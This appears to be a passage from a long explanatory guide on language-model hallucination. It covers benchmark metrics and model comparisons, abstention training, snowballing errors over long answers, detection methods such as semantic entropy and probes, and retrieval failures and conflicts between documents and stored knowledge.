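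accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't get right, not all questions. It is the share of these that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 at its highest reasoning effort. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Even the model with the best knowledge on the list therefore guessed wrong on about 57% of the questions it didn't get right (12/21). Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

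Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model from Liquid AI with about 1.7 billion parameters, came third at 8%, though its low rate was not due to broad knowledge.

LFM3-1.7B's score on a broader test puts an upper limit on its accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis' *Liquid AI*, a page comparing the company's models, gives it a 6 on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, avoiding hallucination on AA-Omniscience makes up 5% of the index, and accuracy on it makes up 10%. The model's hallucination rate of 8% therefore contributes 92 × 0.05 = 4.6 points. Even if all the remaining points came from accuracy, and the 6 was rounded down from just under 6.5, its accuracy could be no more than about 19%. The real figure is likely lower,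 because the model probably earned some points on other benchmarks.

A similar calculation puts Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy between 45% and about 65%. The lower limit follows from Voss's report on its hallucination rate. The upper limit follows from its hallucination rate of 4% and its net score, which can't exceed 64 because three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top three places and the lowest of them scored 64.

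| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest effort | 79% | About 57% | About 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45–65% | 4% | About 2 |
| LFM3-1.7B | At most about 19% | 8% | 6–8 |

LFM3-1.7B gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Fable 5.2, but only because LFM3-1.7B declines to answer most of the questions. A ranking by hallucination rate alone would put it far ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, which answers at least four times as many questions correctly.

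The choice between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon is harder, and depends on how much harm an error does. Claude gives 14 to 34 more correct answers per hundred questions, and about ten more wrong ones. It has the higher net score, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. Gemini becomes better once a wrong answer does enough harm to cancel the good done by several correct ones, with the threshold between 1.3 and 3.5 depending on Gemini's exact accuracy. A writer who checks every claim before publication may well prefer Claude, while someone who passes answers straight to patients may prefer Gemini.

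### A year of gains on the benchmark

When Jackson and colleagues published their first results in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort were the most accurate, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, only 4.8, and a program that answered no questions would have ranked fourth out of 36.

Some smaller models also made fewer errors than larger ones in those results. Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model at the time, had 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, which works out to 22 wrong answers per hundred questions. GPT-5 at high effort gave about 49 wrong answers per hundred, though it also answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Haiku.

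Gemini 3 Pro arrived soon afterwards and raised the best accuracy by 14 percentage points. But The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It gave fewer wrong answers because it had stored more facts, but it was just as likely to guess when it lacked the answer. Its larger store of facts may also partly explain why Google DeepMind (2025) measured a 35% lower error rate for Gemini 3 Pro than for its predecessor on FACTS Parametric, a separate test of stored knowledge.

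The highest accuracy has since risen to 79%. That figure comes from a revised version of the benchmark, with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 scores. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the comparison probably understates the progress.

### Training a model to abstain

Hallucination rates can differ widely between models of the same size. Liquid AI's LFM2-8B-A1B and its successor, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, both have 8.3 billion parameters and use 1.5 billion of them for each token. According to The Daily Pac's *Liquid AI Releases LFM2.5-8B-A1B* (2026), the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 92.5% for the first model to 36.5% for its successor.

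Liquid AI added a training stage meant to make the newer model abstain on questions it can't reliably answer. The stage used a reward based on "avg@k", the average result over k attempts at the same question. The reasoning is presumably that a model that succeeds on only one attempt in eight doesn't reliably know the answer.

The new reward may not account for the whole improvement, because Liquid AI made other changes too. Artificial Analysis lists the older model as one that doesn't reason before answering (*LFM2 8B A1B*) and the newer one as a reasoning model (*LFM2.5-8B-A1B*). But greater size can't be the cause, since the size didn't change.

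Results for the company's smallest models support the same conclusion. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* gives LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking a net score of −83 on the original benchmark, so the model must have answered at least 83% of the questions wrongly. LFM3-1.7B, which is only slightly larger, answers 6–8% of questions wrongly on the revised benchmark.

When a model abstains, it withholds some answers that would have been right. How many it withholds depends on how well it can distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones. Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 50 of them, a 70% chance on 20, and a 10% chance on the other 30.

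| Rule | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 64.5 | 35.5 | 0 |
| Answer if at least 50% likely to be right | 61.5 | 8.5 | 30 |
| Answer if at least 90% likely to be right | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |

The 50% threshold removes 27 errors and loses only three correct answers. Raising it to 90% removes six more errors but loses 14 more correct answers. The 50% threshold would suit almost any user, while the 90% threshold makes sense only if errors are especially harmful.

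A real model can only estimate these probabilities. If its estimates don't separate questions it has a 70% chance of answering correctly from those where the chance is 10%, it will withhold more correct answers for the same reduction in errors. The double-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried was fairly crude at separating such questions.

Refusal of reasonable requests, another worry buyers have about models trained to abstain, was very rare in Dasu and colleagues' study. The 17 models refused only one of 1,547 programming requests that could be satisfied. They also refused just 31% of the requests that contained a trap, so there was room for much more caution, at least with those models and requests.

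A model can have a low hallucination rate because it declines to answer too often, so the rate should always be read together with accuracy. A developer who trains a model to abstain should publish both figures from before and after the training, measured on the same questions. For the Liquid AI pair, The Daily Pac gives exact hallucination rates but describes the newer model's accuracy only as reasonable for its size.

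### Whether more reasoning helps recall

With many models, the user can choose how much reasoning the model writes out before answering. More reasoning helps when the model can calculate or derive the answer, or check one stored fact against another. For instance, it might help a model work out how old someone was at an event if the model has stored the person's birth date and the date of the event, but it can't supply a date the model never stored.

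The results for Claude Fable 5.2 fit this. At three increasing levels of reasoning effort, it answered 77%, 78% and 79% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, but a one-point difference on 3,000 questions could easily be chance. The hallucination rate implied by its net scores stayed between about 56% and 59%, with no clear trend. All three levels involve a lot of reasoning, so we can't tell from these results how Claude would do with none. But GPT-5 came in the top ten for accuracy in 2025 even at minimal effort.

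Reasoning had mixed effects on the references in Smith and colleagues' study.

| Model | Quality without reasoning | Quality with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Reasoning doubled the smallest model's very low score and lowered the scores of the other two. The comparison is imperfect because the models ran at temperature 0 (always choosing the most likely token) without reasoning, but at their default settings with it. Still, the results give no reason to expect that reasoning will make an ordinary model recall references well.

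Reasoning also doesn't reliably lead a model to question a false premise. In Dasu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, erred on 68% of the requests that contained a trap. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model of the same size that doesn't reason first, erred on 37%. The two models were trained differently, so reasoning may not be what made DeepSeek's model worse, but it clearly didn't keep that model from erring often.

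Long reasoning can also leave the user with no answer. MiniMax-M3 used up its limit of 16,384 tokens without replying on 28 of 361 requests, including eight that it could have satisfied. When the researchers raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, it finished 23 of the 28 and still ran out on the other five.

Paying for extra effort from the model is probably worthwhile when an explanation depends on arithmetic or a chain of inference. For a name, date or reference, the money is better spent on looking it up.

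### Why the newest models rarely invent references

Stanford researchers reported in November 2026 that the newest models rarely invent references, a marked change from the early chatbots. Greater size could explain this, since Smith and colleagues' formula predicts that larger models will recall more real papers, but training can have the same effect. Hermes, a version of Llama 3.1 405B that received further training, scored 0.88 for the authenticity of its references, against 0.78 for the base model of the same size.

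A model may also invent fewer references because it offers fewer, or because it searches for them. A study that counts only invented references would then show an improvement even if the model's recall were unchanged. To separate these causes, researchers would need to turn off search, ask for a fixed number of references and count how often each model abstained. Smith and colleagues come close to that design. The best models in their study were still often wrong on obscure topics, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.43.

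The effect of size is especially hard to establish because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how many parameters their leading models have. Smith and colleagues therefore had to leave GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models out of their formula. When Grok 4 led on accuracy, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that more parameters and more computation in pretraining might be responsible, but developers usually increase both together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

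Even published sizes can be ambiguous, because a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token. Across 28 models, Smith and colleagues found that recall followed the total number of parameters fairly well, but mixture-of-experts models did worse than the study's formula predicts from that total. Gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.14 on references, less than Qwen3 14B with reasoning turned off.

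Larger models also tend to be newer, with fresher training data and more work on abstention. Comparing a large model from 2026 with a small one from 2024 therefore reflects two years of progress as well as the difference in size. The fairest comparisons are within families of models that a developer trained in the same way on the same data and released together in several sizes. Few such families exist, and most of the models in them are well behind today's best.

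### Comparing models on the intended work

A buyer can avoid most of these difficulties by testing the candidate models directly, because the buyer only needs to know which model is more reliable, not why. A hundred questions with known answers from the buyer's field are a reasonable start. They should range from famous subjects to obscure ones, because two models that do equally well on famous subjects may differ greatly on the rest.

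It's worth adding perhaps 20 questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up paper, product or regulation with a convincing name. These need to be worded like real work requests, because a model that admits ignorance when asked a casual question may behave differently when asked for a finished page of documentation.

The buyer can then score each model with a penalty for each wrong answer, like the one Kalai and colleagues propose. The penalty should equal the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong one. With a penalty of 3, a model that gets 70 right and 15 wrong scores 25, while one that gets 55 right and 3 wrong scores 46. With a penalty of 0.5, the first model scores higher, 62.5 to 53.5.

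With only a hundred questions, a difference between 12 and 9 wrong answers could easily be chance, while a difference between 12 and 2 is much more likely to be real.

A buyer shouldn't choose a model on short questions alone, partly because a larger model's accuracy can fall faster than a smaller one's as a response gets longer. The buyer should also have the two or three models that do best on those questions write several full explanations, then check every claim in them. If a smaller model does as well as a larger one on both tests, the money saved may be better spent on checking.

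## Controlling errors that build up over a long explanation

A language model predicts each token from the request and everything it has written so far. It keeps no record of which earlier statements were true, so it continues from a false statement just as it would from a true one. In the paragraph about Saturn's moons, for example, the sentence about Halvorsen and Pike builds on the one before it. If the text had said only that astronomers suspect a collision, "confirmed this" would have been a much less natural continuation.

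This problem comes on top of the arithmetic of length, which applies even when errors are unrelated.

### How one false statement leads to the next

Zhang, Press and colleagues named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They put 1,500 yes/no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, asking whether a number was prime, whether a US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working through the question, and then gave reasons for that answer. GPT-4 wrongly denied that 9677 is prime and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason (the product is 9685). In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677.

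ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false supporting claims when shown them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Telling the models to think step by step before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rate to 10% or less on the prime number questions and 30% or less on the flight questions. When an answer was still wrong, the reasoning nearly always contained a snowballed error. Both models are long out of date and many current models reason before they answer, but it still makes sense to ask for the reasons before the conclusion.

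Zhang and colleagues used questions whose supporting claims the models could often judge correctly. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested obscure facts instead. They took 111 answers in which a wrong fact had led to further claims, replaced that fact, and had the model continue from there. Inserting the correct fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, and inserting a different wrong fact reduced it about as much. When asked the question afresh, the models gave the right answer in only two of the 111 cases, so they could rarely have supplied the correct fact themselves.

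Sadi and colleagues suggest that any replacement may interrupt a chain of elaboration, or that the model invented some of the later claims separately and the new text happened to make them less likely. Either way, nearly half of the corrected answers still had a later error, so anyone who corrects the first error has to check the rest too.

### Running out of well-known facts

Later claims can also be less accurate for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. The support rate fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. To test whether early errors caused the decline, they falsified a detail in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and let the model continue. The support rate for the continuation was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% when they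 left the first sentence unchanged.

The length of the preceding text made almost no difference either. But GPT-4o had a lower support rate when it had to write 400 words on one part of a person's life (86.0%) than when it could divide them between two, early life and career (88.3%). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses up its most reliable knowledge and then adds less certain facts.

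The test with the falsified sentence may understate the danger of errors in explanations. Little in a biography depends on the exact date of birth, whereas an explanation may open with a cause that everything else depends on. If an answer about colds begins by claiming that antibiotics kill viruses, its advice on treatment will probably be wrong too.

Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On tasks that required citations, the error rate rose in later turns, and 3–20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared. On coding tasks, the error rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

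### Splitting disagreement into bias and risk

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that snowballing gets worse as models grow. The study covers 11 open models from the Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion) and OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion) families. The models wrote biographies from FActScore, answers to LongFact++, and descriptions of subjects from real chatbot conversations in WildHallucinations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) extended LongFact to make LongFact++ in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. A Claude model split the responses into claims and checked each one against web pages.

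To see where errors arise, Chakrabarti compares each model with a stronger one, usually the largest in its family. The disagreement about a possible next token x is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the probability that the model gives the token and p_O the probability that the stronger model gives it. A positive δ means that the model overrates the token by the stronger model's standard. Averaged over the tokens that the model might write, the squared disagreement splits exactly into two parts:

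E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The average disagreement, E[δ], is the bias. The variance, Var[δ], is the risk, and it is large when the disagreement depends heavily on which token the model samples.

Suppose the text so far is "Fleming discovered penicillin in", and each year is a single token. The model gives 1928 a probability of 80% and 1929 a probability of 20%, while the stronger model gives them 98% and 2%. Then δ is −0.20 for 1928 and 2.30 for 1929. The bias is 0.8 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.30, which is 0.09 when squared, and the risk is 1.00. The two models agree fairly well on average, but one time in five the model writes the wrong year and then continues from it.

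In the Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, uncertainty about the next token jumped at the start of the first false claim, but half of that increase disappeared in less than one token. The risk, measured as a standard deviation, took about three to five tokens to lose half of its increase. For a few words, the model was confident again while the stronger model still detected a problem. This gap is too short to explain, by itself, errors several sentences later.

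### Are larger models less reliable?

The table shows how often the Qwen3 models made unsupported claims on LongFact++. The last two columns, calculated from Chakrabarti's figures, are approximate because the starting rates and relative rises come from different statistical fits.

| Parameters | False at the start | Relative rise | False at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
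| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The relative rise in errors is 11 times as steep for the largest model as for the smallest, but the largest model is still wrong less than half as often at the end of a response. Its support rate over whole responses was 75.2%, compared with 37.1% for the smallest.

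A relative measure also makes weak models look stable. If a model is wrong on 63% of claims at the start, its error rate can rise by at most 59%, because the rate can't exceed 100%. Chakrabarti's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, compares two Qwen3 models on biographies. The smaller one was wrong on 90.1% of claims at the start, so its error rate could rise by at most 11%.

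The slope in log-odds avoids this ceiling. On LongFact++, it rose from 0.40 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.14 for the largest, but most of the increase had occurred by 4 billion parameters. On biographies, the slope was lower for the largest Llama and OLMo models than for the smallest.

Between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, risk fell in absolute size, but its share of the squared disagreement rose from 31% to 49% because the squared bias fell faster.

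The title is therefore right only if "reliability" means how well a model maintains its initial accuracy. In the ordinary sense, the larger models were more reliable, though on WildHallucinations their lead nearly disappeared by the end. There, the error rate rose from 45.0% to about 85% for Qwen3's largest model and from 89.0% to about 92% for its smallest. None of these models is close to the frontier, and all of them ran with reasoning off. Fan and colleagues tested stronger models on deliberately hard questions, and GPT-5 nano was wrong 85.1% of the time, GPT-5 mini 75.9% and GPT-5 71.8%.

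*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), however, found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of WildHallucinations responses. Chakrabarti used only 48 subjects from that set and left out those on which models were nearly always or nearly never right, so a decline in accuracy on the remaining subjects could be hard to see in the whole set.

The opening of a long explanation is a poor sample for checking its accuracy. In the largest Qwen3 model's LongFact++ responses, about 11% of the first claims were false, and the rate near the end was about two and a half times as high.

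### How often a second error follows

Chakrabarti also compared each claim with the one before it. The figures below cover only responses that contain both supported and unsupported claims, to reduce the effect of difficult topics.

| Qwen3 model | False after a supported claim | False after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
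| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio grows with model size, but the difference stays at 20 or 21 percentage points from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The ratio keeps rising because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim.

These figures don't prove that one error causes the next. A response may start with familiar facts and move on to obscure ones, where errors would cluster anyway. Even if the whole difference is causal, snowballing would account for only about a fifth of the 8-billion model's errors, assuming each claim depends only on the one before it. Under that assumption, the model would get about 37% of its claims wrong in the long run, compared with 29% without the extra errors after a false claim.

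### Reducing risk while the model writes

To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti had the stronger model score every step as the weaker one wrote. Wherever the weaker model gave far too little probability to the stronger model's preferred token, the program briefly replaced the weaker model's probabilities with values proportional to

p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average disagreement. The λ term makes tokens less likely the further their disagreement is from μ, and ν keeps the average at μ. The change therefore reduces the risk but does not affect the bias.

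Across six models, false claims in the rest of the response fell by 35–74%. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the rate of false claims fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. The responses stayed about as long and contained nearly as many claims. Increasing the risk instead brought little or no improvement in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that disturbing the text was not enough on its own.

The true effect is probably smaller than reported, because the tests on Qwen3 and OLMo used only about 20 responses per model and Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results. Chakrabarti describes the reduction as an upper limit and says the method is not ready for use. The method also needs a stronger model running at every step, and anyone who has one could ask it to write the explanation instead.

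In a second experiment, Chakrabarti reduced the risk only in the gap between two consecutive false claims, which prevented 21–60% of the second false claims. This is weaker evidence because the second claim in each pair was originally false, so any change to the text before it could have made some of these claims true. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the intervention prevented 33–39%, but half of the claims that follow a false one are true even without it.

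### Detecting errors from the model's own uncertainty

Since invented details often change when a user repeats a question, the spread of the answers can serve as a warning. Semantic entropy measures how much they differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, a program samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, and calculates

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

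where p_k is the share of answers in group k.

Suppose we ask a model five times when a small bridge opened, and it answers "1931", "It opened in 1931", "The opening was in 1931", "1934" and "1929". Grouped by meaning, the answers form three groups with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if all five differed. A checker can set a threshold and look up the claims whose entropy exceeds it.

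Suppose the bridge opened in 1931, but the explanation already gives the year as 1934. If the model generates the next sentence five times, it may write each time that the bridge was 90 years old in 2024. The entropy is then zero, although the age is wrong.

Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a response. These follow-on errors were nearly four times as common as first errors.

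Part of the drop may come from the method, which compared each claim with 25 complete new responses to the same request and recorded whether each response supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. A detail that depends on something invented in one response may not appear in any of the 25 new ones. All 25 would then count as "neither", which also gives an entropy of zero. A checker should therefore treat a claim that no other sample repeats as doubtful, whatever its entropy.

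ChatGPT and GPT-4 recognised most of their snowballed errors in a new conversation, so a model may have knowledge that its uncertainty doesn't reflect while it is writing. This qualifies Chakrabarti's description of follow-on errors as invisible to the model itself, although a model can't calculate the risk of them without the stronger model's probabilities.

### Reading a model's internal activity

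A probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of error in a network's internal activity. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. The simplest probe multiplies the activity at each token by a set of learned weights and turns the sum into a probability. The table gives results for long answers by Llama 3.3 70B. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false detail scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

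| Method | AUC | False details caught when 10% of true ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with small added changes to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

If an explanation contains 100 such details and ten are false, the best probe would catch about seven of them and also flag nine true ones. These flags would be useful for deciding what to look up first, but not for deleting claims automatically. Obeso and colleagues made a model stop and abstain as soon as a probe flagged something in a short answer. This meaningfully reduced hallucinations, but the model also lost about half of its correct answers.

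The labels used to train and test the probes were also imperfect. In a check, the AI labeller missed about a fifth of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details. Because the probes detect invented details, they can miss a false connection between real things, such as "antibiotics kill viruses".

Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't normally access the internals of those companies' models, but they can run the finished text through an open model and probe that model's internals instead. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC when used on another model's text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a separate "observer" model in this way. The probe itself takes less than half a millisecond, and most of the computation goes into running the observer.

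A buyer should still test a detector on the work it will be used for. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that performance depended on the task and the model. Access to the model's internal activity raised the best achievable results but didn't guarantee an improvement.

### Asking a second model to check

A second model can check claims directly, but the surrounding text can influence its verdict. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers when it saw them with their original reasoning. It accepted 18.4% when false statements were added at the start of that reasoning, and 39.2% when they were added at the end. Giving the checker one claim at a time in a new conversation is safer, with causal claims kept whole.

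Early checks catch more errors than late ones. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied a chain of AI agents that turned raw facts into an approved conclusion over four stages. Checking between the stages reduced the share of errors that got through by 42.2 percentage points compared with running the same checks at the end. The check after the first stage alone caught 75.4% of the errors, because they were still plain numbers that a program could compare with reference values. An explanation about causes may contain fewer claims that are this easy to check.

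Corrections can also introduce errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), one model checked claims about heart disease against guidelines and another rewrote those that failed. An audit found 284 hallucinations in the first drafts and 49 real errors in the final answers, including 17 that the corrections had introduced. In some cases, the checker had rejected a correct claim and the rewriting model made it false.

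### Choosing how to write a long explanation

The simplest option is to ask for a shorter explanation. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, 5.5% of claims were unsupported at 100 words and 9.5% at about 500. If both lengths have the same number of claims per word, the longer version contains between eight and nine times as many unsupported claims. A shorter explanation leaves out detail, so the reader should specify which steps it must include and can ask about the rest separately.

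Another option is to generate each part in a new conversation that contains only the request and facts that someone has checked. An invented reference in one part then can't become a premise in the next. This takes more requests, and the parts may repeat or contradict each other, so a person has to compare them. Each part should also be short, since a long passage on one narrow topic can require details the model can't reliably supply.

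When later steps depend on earlier ones, it is better to check the first doubtful claim before the model continues. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) automates this for mathematics. A program tests each completed claim while the model is still writing. If one fails, the program stops the model, discards everything after the faulty step, adds a short note that describes the error without giving the right answer, and lets the model resume.

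A writer can do much the same by hand. In the Saturn paragraph, the writer would stop at the collision, reword it as something astronomers suspect, and delete the sentence about Halvorsen and Pike before asking the model to continue. This takes time, some of the discarded text will have been correct, and the new continuation also needs checking.

Doubtful claims in a finished explanation can be deleted or rewritten. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared the two approaches on 7,926 claims, of which a checker had flagged 3,014. Deleting all the flagged claims kept 62% of the total, while rewriting or replacing them where possible kept 79%. Since a rewrite can introduce a new error, it is best to rewrite only the flagged claims that the explanation needs, check the new wording, and delete the other flagged ones.

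## Supplying the facts instead of relying on the model's memory

Retrieval gives a model documents to work from, so gaps in its stored knowledge matter less. If the model hasn't learned when a bridge opened, sending the sentence back for correction won't supply the date, but a retrieved document can. The accuracy of the explanation then depends on which documents the system finds and how closely the model follows them.

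### From question to citation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with web search how many moons Saturn has. The model first decides whether to search. If it does, it writes a query, such as "Saturn number of moons 2026", and a search engine returns a list of pages, usually with a short extract from each. The system selects a few pages, fetches some of their text and adds it to the model's input. The model then writes an answer and attaches links to some of its sentences. Its stored knowledge still influences every step, including how it words the query and how it fills in details the pages leave out.

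*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines where this process fails. Over 14 days in February 2026, the researchers generated 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC stories in six languages and put them to six chatbots with search turned on. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly. Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the questions, did best, at 95.6%. Three AI judges sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause, and the table groups these causes by step.

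| Step | What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Search and fetch | Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Select | Used a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Write | Put its own reasoning ahead of the source | 8.2% |
| Write | Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| Write | Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Write | Confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
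| Write | Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% |
| Format | Had the right information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |

All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the shares are approximate.

A model may not use its search tool, just as most models did not use the date tool in the test on Vietnam's provinces. An answer written without a search often has no links, but it can sound as confident as one based on search results, and it may well be right. When Suzgun and colleagues turned search off for the US and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31–46 percentage points, but the models still got 51–61% right, partly by guessing among five options.

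If the user's question contains a mistake, the model may search for material that fits it. To test this, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in some questions. For example, the BBC had described a group of nine people killed in an avalanche, and the altered question asked who the six survivors were. One option repeated the description of the dead, but the right choice was "insufficient information". Four models that answered 88–96% of ordinary questions correctly got only 19–70% of the altered ones right. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

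When the system selects a poor source, it usually links to a real page on the right subject that covers a different year, country or group. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, while English-language sources gave 10–12%, and models answered from the English ones. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, with an average score of 79% against 89–91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. All the queries came from servers in the United States, so users in India might see less of this. Some of the answers counted as errors reflect disagreements between sources.

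The search tool may be unable to open the best source, in which case the model has to rely on someone else's account of it. The BBC, for example, restricts automated access to its site. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 cited it for 28.5% of its answers.

Errors at the writing step affected only about 2% of all answers, but the questions were multiple-choice and each asked for a single fact. An explanation with 20 cited claims gives a model many more chances to misreport a good source.

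How often a model cites pages is a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its responses and answered 85.0% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro cited at least one in 84.7% and answered 93.7% correctly.

### When a document contradicts stored knowledge

Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model with a knowledge cutoff before that final has stored Argentina as the champion, but a retrieved match report names Spain. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes it from an intra-memory conflict, in which the training data contained both versions of the fact.

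Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical request stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital. Larger models were more likely to answer from memory. Across the models and six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between size and reliance on memory was 0.53, where 1 would mean that reliance always increased with size.

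A model can only keep to a fact it has stored, so this doesn't show that large models are inherently more resistant to contradicting statements. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name any of the books' authors even without a contradicting statement. Training also mattered. Ministral 3's instruction-tuned versions answered from memory 21 percentage points more often than the base models, while its reasoning versions did so 5 points less often. Rewording the question alone could shift the rate by up to 95 points.

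Every model also became more likely to accept the false fact when Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare statement in the document with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five larger and more widely used models on 450 questions, many of them about films and books. Each model was given a confident false sentence under several conditions. In one, the sentence came before the question. In another, the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn. In a third, run on 100 of the questions, the instructions said that the document might contain errors and that the model should use its own knowledge.

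| Model | Followed the false sentence when it came first | After the model had answered | When told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When the instructions said to use only the document, all five models followed it every time.

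The first column overstates how often the models gave up something they knew, because they answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence. But on the best-known third of the subjects, four of the five models followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time. DeepSeek V3's 53.4% also calls for caution, because about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither the correct answer nor the false one.

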